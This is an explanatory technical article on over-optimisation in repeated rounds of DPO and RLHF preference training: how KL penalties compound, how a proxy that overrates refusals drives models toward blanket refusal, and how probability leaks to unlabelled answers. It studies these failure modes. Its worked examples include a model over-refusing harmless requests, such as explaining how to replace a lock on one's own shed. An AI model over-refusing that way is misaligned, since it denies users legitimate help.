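# Over-optimisation in repeated rounds of preference training, and what safety evaluations can show about it

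## Background: preference training, repeated rounds and safety scores

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model has learned to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, and has usually also learned to respond to instructions by training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will choose, and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that does not need a separate reward model.

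Developers often repeat preference training. The new model writes fresh answers, a person or a program compares them, and another round of training begins. When the aim is safety, developers usually measure success with a score, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. That score can keep improving after the model has stopped getting safer. Whether repetition makes this more likely depends on seemingly minor details of the set-up.

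### One pair

Suppose a user asks how to get through the lock on a neighbour's front door while the neighbour is away. The model writes two answers, one that declines and suggests ringing the neighbour and another that lists tools and steps. A labeller picks the refusal. The training record contains only the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). It doesn't include the labeller's reason, which may have been concern about burglary or just a liking for the politer tone.

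To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

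RLHF and DPO share one objective, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from where the model started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the set $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's answers to them. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the answers it was learned from,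 and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the refusal has a reward 0.2 higher than the lock-picking instructions, then at β = 0.1 its odds against them grow by a factor of $e^{2}$, about 7.4. At β = 0.5 they grow by about 1.5. A smaller β therefore allows more movement. (The literature is not always careful here. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, describe a large β as the setting at which the policy may drift too far, which is the wrong way round for this objective.)

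DPO comes from reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels as soon as one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities under two language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q(y_w)-\beta\log q(y_l)\big)\big]$$

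Here $q(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of pairs. Each term $\beta\log q(y)$ is an answer's implicit reward, and the difference inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

In an invented example for the lock pair, β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the instructions −35, so the instructions start out about 150 times more likely. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both log ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Suppose training raises the refusal's log-probability to −32 and lowers that of the instructions to −47. The log ratios are then +8 and −12, the margin is 0.1 × (8 + 12) = 2, and the loss falls to 0.127.

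Now suppose training instead lowers the refusal to −50 and the instructions to −65. The margin is again 2 and the loss again 0.127, although the refusal has become less probable than at the start. The probability both answers lost has gone to other answers, which nobody has labelled. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cite several reports of this happening during DPO, with the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both falling.

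The gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 at a margin of 2. This factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so further training on a pair keeps widening its margin. The loss also has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. The reference model appears only in ratios on the answers in the data, so the loss does not directly limit how far the policy moves on other answers.

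### One round, and the next

The original DPO recipe ran once, on a fixed set of pairs. A round of repeated DPO goes roughly like this:

1. The developer picks a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy writes several answers to each.
3. A labeller scores or compares the answers, and the developer keeps the best and the worst as a pair.
4. The developer freezes a reference model and trains the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss.
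5. The trained policy goes back to step 2, usually with new prompts.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the common version of repeated preference training. Developers fit a preference model once on existing pairs, then use it unchanged as the labeller in all $T$ rounds while the policy changes. Each round typically uses a separate $1/T$ of the prompts.

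Almost every step can be done in more than one way. The answers can come from the current policy, an older model, people, a stronger model or a mixture of these. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies IPO, a close relative of DPO, uses an adjustable parameter to set the mix, from answers written entirely by the current policy to answers from a frozen source. The labeller can be a person, a reward model, an AI judge or the policy itself.

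Repeated rounds also require a choice about what to do with preference pairs from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares three options: using only the newest data, pooling everything, or sampling from every round so that the total stays constant. The paper studies RLHF, where each round also retrains a reward model. Its options for the data carry over directly to DPO, but its options for combining successive reward models have a counterpart in DPO only if someone retrains the labeller between rounds.

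They also vary the model that each round starts from. Continual training starts from the previous round's model, while reset training starts from the original model and carries over only the data. Wolf and colleagues add a compromise, in which each round starts partway between the previous round's starting point and the model that round produced. Reset training discards the progress made in earlier rounds along with any bad habits. Continual training keeps both, and a bad habit from an early round may be hard to unlearn later.

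The choice of reference model is separate from the choice of starting model, though descriptions often treat them as one. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the inner features of other models, follows the usual practice over two rounds. In the first round, the fine-tuned starting model is also the reference. In the second, the model from round one becomes the reference and generates the new pairs, so the penalty for moving away from the reference starts again from zero. A developer could instead continue from the latest model and keep the original as reference, or use a blend, as Fu and Xue do when they merge the models from all earlier rounds into one reference.

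### Three kinds of self-generated data

People use "self-generated" for at least three arrangements, and the differences matter a great deal for what can go wrong.

| Arrangement | Who wrote the preferred answer | Who wrote the rejected answer | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy answers, outside labeller | The policy | The policy | A person, reward model or other AI judge |
| Self-judged preferences | Usually the policy | Usually the policy | The policy's own judgement |
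| Own answer preferred by construction | The policy | Another source, or the policy under other instructions | A fixed rule |

In the standard form of repeated DPO, the current policy writes the candidate answers and an outside labeller judges which are better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classes iterative DPO as on-policy because the current policy writes the candidates. The term describes only who writes the answers, not who labels them. If the labeller is fixed, any blind spots it has stay the same from round to round.

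In some preference training, the model judges its own answers instead of relying on an outside judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B both answered prompts and graded the answers for its own DPO training, over three iterations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the grading prompt awards up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are tied. Because the same model writes and grades the answers, training can change its grading errors from one round to the next.

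The theoretical set-up in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses no grading prompt, and the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. In the lock example, the instructions would get −35 and the refusal −40, so training would favour the instructions. This rule reinforces the answers the model already tends to give. Results about it do not necessarily hold for a model that grades its answers against written criteria.

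In the last arrangement, nobody judges the answers. A developer might have the model answer the lock question with a safety instruction in the prompt, have it answer again without one, and mark the first answer as better every time. Or the developer might always mark the model's answer as better than one from an older, weaker model. The label then follows from how the answer was produced and carries no information about whether this particular answer is good. SPIN, a method that *SIRI* (2025) summarises, always marks a human-written answer as better than the model's own. It also uses self-generated data, but training pushes the model away from its own output. A finding about "training on the model's own data" therefore means little unless one knows whether the model's answers were marked as better or worse, and who or what decided that.

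### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In preference training, the measure is a learned or automated stand-in for what people want, and training makes it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named the effect and introduced a way to study it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised answers against the proxies and measured both the proxy and gold scores at every stage. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

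Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy while the true goal stalls or gets worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the word only for the range where true reward strictly falls as proxy reward rises. The definition is harder to apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model whose score can be tracked. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) concede that the idea is not well defined for such methods, and their experiments use GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The proxy is somewhat easier to identify in repeated DPO, because the labeller picks the pairs in every round and the proxy is therefore whatever the labeller rewards.

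Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training pairs and does badly on new pairs from the same labeller. Held-out pairs expose overfitting but need not expose over-optimisation, because the policy may also do very well by the labeller's standards on new prompts. In those 2024 experiments, runs with a loose penalty did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, before any pair had been repeated, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

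Over-optimisation also differs from labelling errors, which are pairs marked the wrong way round before any training starts. Fu and Xue introduce such errors deliberately, swapping the two answers with a probability of 10% in their main runs, and treat the accumulated damage over rounds as a form of over-optimisation. Each can make the other worse. But in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the labels contained no errors, because the answer with the higher gold score always won, and the gold score still fell. The small reward models had learned from a limited number of comparisons and were wrong about answers far from them. Aouad and colleagues derive, in a simplified model, that the amount of movement the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

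A made-up case shows how this could happen in safety training. A labeller compares refusals with lock-picking instructions and correctly prefers the refusal every time. The preferred refusals also tend to express suspicion of any mention of locks, so after a few rounds the model declines to explain how to replace the lock on one's own shed.

### Four quantities that can move apart

The training metrics developers watch are the loss, the margin and the pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. These figures show whether the policy has learned the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task and found little or no relation between a DPO model's pair accuracy and how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries. *More is Less* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in safety training.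 When the pairs combined a model's own answers with answers from outside, the loss fell quickly but the model still resisted attacks poorly. The paper suggests that such pairs let a model separate the answers by superficial patterns, which would explain the low loss but remains a hypothesis.

The next measure is the judge's score, which is either the reward a reward model assigns or the rate at which an AI judge prefers the new model's answers to the old one's. Judges have biases, and it matters a good deal whether the same judge also labelled the training data. Fu and Xue used one reward model, UltraRM-13B, both to label each round's pairs and to report "gold" reward, so a rise in that reward is a rise in the training signal. Their other measure, a comparison by GPT-4.1-nano, is more independent.

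Safety metrics count behaviour on a set of test prompts. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, according to a judge. These requests are often disguised or reworded to get past a model's defences. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer that doesn't help with the harmful request. Some answers refuse only part of a request, so *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) counts partial refusals separately from full ones.

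Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for, an example from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate and an attack success rate of zero, so neither number is very informative without the over-refusal rate. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models tested go up to about GPT-4o, and the newer ones tended to over-refuse less. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of 200 unsafe prompts and 9.2% of 250 safe ones, which means it did not refuse 48 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly refused 23 of the safe ones.

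The last quantity is harm to people, and none of the others measures it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) identify the gaps between the attack success rate and safety. The judge, which may be as crude as a search for certain phrases, stands in for an ideal criterion of undesirable behaviour that researchers rarely have access to. That criterion is itself a stand-in for the concept of safety. One could define undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it precisely without learning anything about safety. They also note that most studies of such attacks equate safety with refusal, which others increasingly question.

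In the lock example, refusing prevents a burglary only if the user meant to commit one and had no other way to learn the method. Refusing someone locked out of their own house at night does a little harm, but still counts as a success on any test that categorises the question as burglary. To measure harm directly, researchers would need to know who asks such questions and what they do with the answers, which neither preference pairs nor test prompts record.

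## What the mathematics predicts for repeated DPO

Under ideal conditions, T rounds of DPO with an unchanged labeller produce the same policy as one round with β divided by T, if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Real training violates several of the assumptions behind this result, which can make the outcome milder or worse than predicted.

### How the rounds add up

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_t(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ after $t$ rounds. In the next round the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r_t$, and $\pi_t$ is the reference. The exact solution given earlier for DPO's objective then becomes

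$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\beta}}{Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026), which uses a language model's preferences to train scientific generators, derives this step for a reward that can change from round to round.

Substituting each round into the next gives

$$\pi_T(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(y)\Big)$$

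If the reward $r$ is the same in every round, the exponent after $T$ rounds is $Tr/\beta$, the same as after a single round at $\beta/T$. Six rounds at β = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one round at about 0.083. Because the penalty limits only the size of each step, the procedure doesn't limit the total distance from the original model.

If the developer instead keeps the original model as the reference throughout, the optimum is $\pi_0\exp(r_t/\beta)$, suitably normalised. Earlier rewards don't affect this optimum, so repeating the round with an unchanged labeller leaves it the same. In this idealised setting, whether a round starts from the latest model (continual training) or from the original (reset training) affects how quickly it approaches the optimum, but not where the optimum is.

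*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies a reference proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\pi_0^{1-\alpha}$, where α runs from 0 (always the original model) to 1 (always the latest model). For a constant reward, the exponent after many rounds approaches $r/(\beta(1-\alpha))$. At α = 0.5, the model can never move further than two rounds at α = 1 would take it. At α = 0.9, the limit is ten such rounds, so a small share of the original model in the reference may not restrain the model much.

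Correcting the labeller between rounds changes how its errors add up. The total error from a constant bias grows as $T$, the number of rounds, while errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the proxy slightly overrates refusing. The numbers are invented:

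| | Safe, helpful answer | Blanket refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Proxy reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| True value | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, each round multiplies the three probabilities by $e^{1.6}$ (about 4.95), $e^{2}$ (about 7.39) and 1, then rescales them so they add up to 1.

| Round | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
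|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 67.7% | 30.1% | 2.2% | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 59.9% | 39.7% | 0.4% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 50.2% | 49.7% | 0.07% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 40.4% | 59.6% | 0.01% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.002% | 0.94 | 0.52 |

In every round, the harmful share falls and the proxy reward rises. True value peaks at round 2 and is slightly below its starting level by round 6. A developer who tracked only the attack success rate would have no reason to stop, although only 2.2 percentage points of harmful answers remain after round 2.

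The turning point has a simple explanation. If $s$ is the number of rounds, treated as a continuous quantity, then

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_s[v]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_s(v,r)$$

where $v$ is the true value and the covariance is over the current policy's answers. At the start, most of the variation is between harmful answers and the rest, and there the proxy is right. The covariance is 0.165. Once the harmful answers have nearly gone, the remaining variation is between helping and refusing, and there the proxy is wrong. By the end of round 2 the covariance is about −0.015. The proxy has not changed at all in the meantime.

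The KL divergence from the previous model would be a misleading warning sign here. By the sixth round, the divergence from the original model has reached 1.18, but the divergence from the previous model has fallen from 0.22 in the first round to 0.018, which makes training look as if it is settling down.

With the original model as a fixed reference, the policy would stay at the round 1 row no matter how many rounds followed. With α = 0.5 it would approach the round 2 row, and with α = 0.9 it would approach the tenth round of the compounded version, where true value is about 0.36. Correcting the labeller also works, at least in theory. If its rewards matched the true values from round 7 onwards, a single round would bring true value back from 0.52 to 0.75.

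That recovery assumes that helpful answers still turn up in the training data. By round 20 of the uncorrected process, they would make up about 0.17% of answers. A batch of eight samples would contain at least one only about 1.3% of the time, so even a perfect labeller would rarely have a helpful answer to prefer.

The decline happens only because the proxy reward is highest for the wrong answer. If the refusal's proxy reward had been 0.7, the same compounding would have moved the model steadily towards the helpful answer, and more rounds would have been better.

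### Preferences that go round in a circle

The example also assumes that each answer has a single reward, so that answers can be ranked. Some preferences form a cycle and can't be ranked. A judge might prefer a detailed answer to a brief one because it is more useful, a brief answer to a refusal because of its tone, and a refusal to a detailed answer because it seems less risky.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses such a cycle for IPO and finds that the policy can keep cycling indefinitely. If the judge makes each of the three choices with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and all pairs come from the current model, the balanced policy becomes unstable when $\alpha^2+a^2/(3\tau^2)>1$, where τ is the weight on the KL penalty (the paper's β is 1/τ). When the latest model is the reference, α is 1 and the balanced policy is always unstable. When α is 0.5 and the judge makes each choice with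 90% probability (a = 0.4), it is unstable if τ is below about 0.27.

When preferences form a consistent ranking, the paper proves that always using the latest model as the reference makes training collapse onto the top-ranked answer. It reports the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. Its experiments used human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset to build 4,924 consistently ordered sets of four answers and 118 cyclic ones, then ran the update equation for 3,000 steps. Both collapse and oscillation appeared, more strongly with a larger α or a weaker penalty. The experiments did not involve a language model, so they test the equations against realistic preferences but do not show how closely real training follows them.

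### Probability on answers that nobody labelled

So far every answer has had a known reward. In practice, a developer has labels for a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the DPO loss depends only on differences between the two answers in each pair.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) turn this into a proposition. They write each pair as a vector with +1 at the preferred answer, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, and stack the vectors into a matrix $Q$. The loss depends on the policy only through $Q(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so any change to the log-probabilities that $Q$ maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. If some such change involves only answers in the data, and every prompt has at least one answer outside the data, then the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on answers outside the data. The proof lowers the probability of answers in the data along a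 direction that doesn't change the loss, then gives the freed probability to an answer outside the data so that the total is still one.

Their smallest example has three answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other the reverse. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches this minimum, and so, in the limit, does (0, 0, 1), which puts all the probability on an answer that appears in neither label. The contradiction is needed only to give the loss a minimum. With a single label, the loss would keep falling as the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ grew, and the policy could still lower the probability of both.

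To test whether training does what the loss permits, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem. The network picked one of three actions at each step, and the training data was a single preference between two sequences. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two labelled sequences fell.

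Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, try to explain why both labelled answers become less likely. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, the derivatives of the DPO loss satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

When the preferred answer has probability 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.004, the derivative of the DPO loss is 100 times larger for the rejected answer's probability than for the preferred answer's. As the rejected answer's probability $\pi^-$ approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit (for β below 1) and the preferred answer's derivative approaches zero. Training then mostly makes the rejected answer less likely. Because the two answers often share words and patterns, the preferred answer also becomes less likely, and the lost probability goes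 to other answers.

This argument depends mostly on the answers sharing words. Per unit of log-probability, the two pulls are equal and opposite. If the model were a lookup table with a separate score for every answer, a training step on one pair would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. The preferred answer could then only become more likely, so its probability can fall only if the answers' scores are coupled in some way.

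Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar diagnosis from a different example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A model gives a decent answer (reward 0.5) half the time, a useless one (reward 0) 40% of the time, and each of two rare answers 5% of the time. The learner knows that one rare answer is excellent (reward 1) and the other useless, but not which. With ten comparisons, there is about a one in eight chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 raises the useless rare answer from 5% to 94% and cuts the decent answer from 50% to 6%. Every answer in the data loses probability because the learner extrapolated confidently to an answer it had never observed.

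Falling probabilities on preferred answers do not by themselves mean that training has failed. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log ratio on those answers is then roughly minus a KL divergence, so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model in any direction. In their summarisation runs, quality first improved as the log ratio fell, then got worse.

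Repetition may reduce this problem. Yan and colleagues built a toy model with four prompts and ten answers, of which four were preferred for some prompt, four were only ever rejected and two were absent from the data. They gave the labelled answers a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate fresh samples from the model, or 0.02 to imitate answers from elsewhere. When the preferred and rejected answers both started at 0.12, the best answer reached a probability of about 0.6 and little probability leaked to the unseen answers. Rejected answers take longer to reach the extreme region when their starting probability is high. Sampling new pairs from the model in every round keeps it high, so fresh data can limit leakage even while a biased labeller's preferences compound.

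### Near-certain preferences, and what IPO changes

The β in DPO is a weaker restraint than it looks when the labeller is nearly always sure. Suppose the labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$. The loss for that pair is lowest when the margin equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the gap between the two log ratios is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

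At β = 0.1 the gap is 22 for $p=0.9$, 46 for $p=0.99$ and 69 for $p=0.999$. At $p=1$ it is infinite for every β. In that case DPO overfits the preferences at the expense of the KL term, an argument made for IPO and restated in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023).

This is the normal case in repeated DPO. A reward model that scores several answers and marks the highest as preferred will make the same choice every time. Even with an uncertain human labeller, a pair that appears once has only one label, so the data don't record how close the decision was. How far the policy moves in a round then depends heavily on the learning rate and when the developer stops training, and the equivalence with β/T no longer holds.

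IPO replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared one, which Rafailov and colleagues write as $(m-1)^2$, where $m$ is the margin. If a labeller prefers $y_w$ with probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of $2p-1$, so the gap in log ratios is $(2p-1)/\beta$. At β = 0.1, this gap is 8 for $p=0.9$ and 10 for $p=1$. Unlike under the sigmoid loss, the gap stays finite even when the labeller is certain, and further training on the same pair pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

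The cap applies to one round, so if the reference moves to the latest model each time, the allowed gap grows by up to $1/\beta$ per round and can reach $T/\beta$ after T rounds. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out a second weakness. IPO controls the ratio between two answers but leaves their separate probabilities free, so with sparse data many policies are equally good and the KL restraint can fail anyway. The toy results above fit this objection, since IPO also moved probability onto unlabelled sequences.

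### Guarantees for a single round

Some methods come with proofs that they avoid over-optimisation, in a sense borrowed from reinforcement learning theory. The proofs use a coverage coefficient,

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

which measures how well answers sampled from the reference cover a policy π. It equals 1 for the reference itself. For a policy that always gives one particular answer, it is one divided by that answer's reference probability, so 2 for the decent answer in the example of Huang and colleagues and 20 for a rare one. A robust method should compete with any well-covered policy using a reasonable number of comparisons. Standard DPO's requirement instead grows with the worst coverage of any policy it might have chosen.

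Huang and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by changing one function in DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. The extra term corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when an answer becomes many times more likely than under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to roughly $e^{R/\beta}$, while the new optimum can multiply it by up to roughly $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the four-answer example with the same wrong guess, the useless rare answer now gets 26% and the decent one 72%.

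Their theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $V$ a bound on differences in implicit reward. Both answers in each pair must come from the reference model, the labels must follow Bradley-Terry with the true reward, and the candidate policies must include the regularised optimum. Reaching this rate also requires tuning β to the coverage of $\pi^*$, which nobody knows in advance.

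*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the pairs come from a known model. This matters because developers often use public datasets whose answers came from a pool of other systems. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the pairs into several subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate an answer, it adjusts the adapters' probabilities to make them comparable and takes the lowest, so an answer needs support from all the adapters.

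The proof covers only the tabular case, with a finite list of prompts and answers and a separate value for each. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and free text has an enormous number of possible answers. The experiments are more encouraging. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from many models, PEPO's best versions beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama 8B model and 87.2% for Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for chi-squared preference optimisation. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped.

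Neither guarantee carries over to repeated DPO as it stands. Barla and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable as an intermediate training step, because its output is a procedure for combining several models, which leaves no single model to train in the next round. Chi-squared preference optimisation does produce a single model, and on-policy pairs satisfy its assumption about where the answers come from. But it only limits how far the policy moves from the reference, and these limits multiply across rounds if the reference is updated. In the worked example above, the helpful answer's share would eventually be multiplied by 0.81 each round instead of 0.67, so the policy would still end up refusing everything, but more slowly.

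Both proofs treat the labels as noisy but unbiased evidence about the true reward, and the guarantees protect against having too few comparisons where they matter. If the labeller consistently overrates refusals, the theorems hold with the labeller's reward in place of the true one. Every adapter in PEPO then learns the same bias, so taking the lowest probability across them does not remove it, and more data would only make them agree more closely.

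Repeating DPO can help with the errors that the proofs do address. Huang and colleagues attribute over-optimisation partly to missing coverage. As evidence, they cite online methods, which collect new feedback as the policy changes. In the four-answer example, a second round would sample the useless rare answer almost every time, and an accurate labeller would soon mark it down.

### What the theory of self-rewarding training proves

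*Why Self-Rewarding Works* asks why a model that supplies its own reward should improve at all. Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the answer that the model itself finds most likely. If the top answer has probability 0.5 for every prompt, κ is 2. Long answers make κ enormous, since the probability of a sequence is a product over its words. An answer of 100 tokens whose every token has probability 0.9 has a κ of about 38,000.

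The first theorem covers a single round and counts a prompt as a failure if the model's own top answer ends up with a probability of at most one half. In some hard cases, every self-rewarding method fails on a share of prompts that is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. If $\kappa_0$ is as large as $n$, one round can't reliably help.

The second theorem covers T rounds, each with $n$ new pairs and the previous model as reference. The share of prompts on which the top answer's probability is still no more than $1-\delta$ is at most of the order of

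$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right]$$

Here, over all prompts and rounds, γ is the smallest log-probability gap between the top answer and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability of any top answer. The theorem also assumes a small β and a class of models that contains each round's optimum. The second term in the brackets reflects the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with T. The paper's explanation is that early rounds make the model more consistent with itself, which lowers κ and makes later rounds reliable.

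With the definitions as printed, however, the bound shows much less benefit from iteration than this suggests. The minimum $c$ includes round 0, so no top answer of the starting model has a probability below $c$, and $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is then never larger than the term that stays, so going from one round to infinitely many improves the bound by at most a factor of two. Excluding the starting model from the minimum would avoid this, but would require a proof that $c$ stays reasonably large in later rounds.

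The more important question for safety is what the model converges to. The reward is $r_t=\log\pi_t$, and putting this into the one-round solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta},\qquad \pi_T\propto\pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

(The paper's objective and its loss use β in opposite senses, and these formulas use the loss's convention.) Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the largest one larger without changing which is largest. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of rounds here, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of rounds with an outside labeller and a constant reward.

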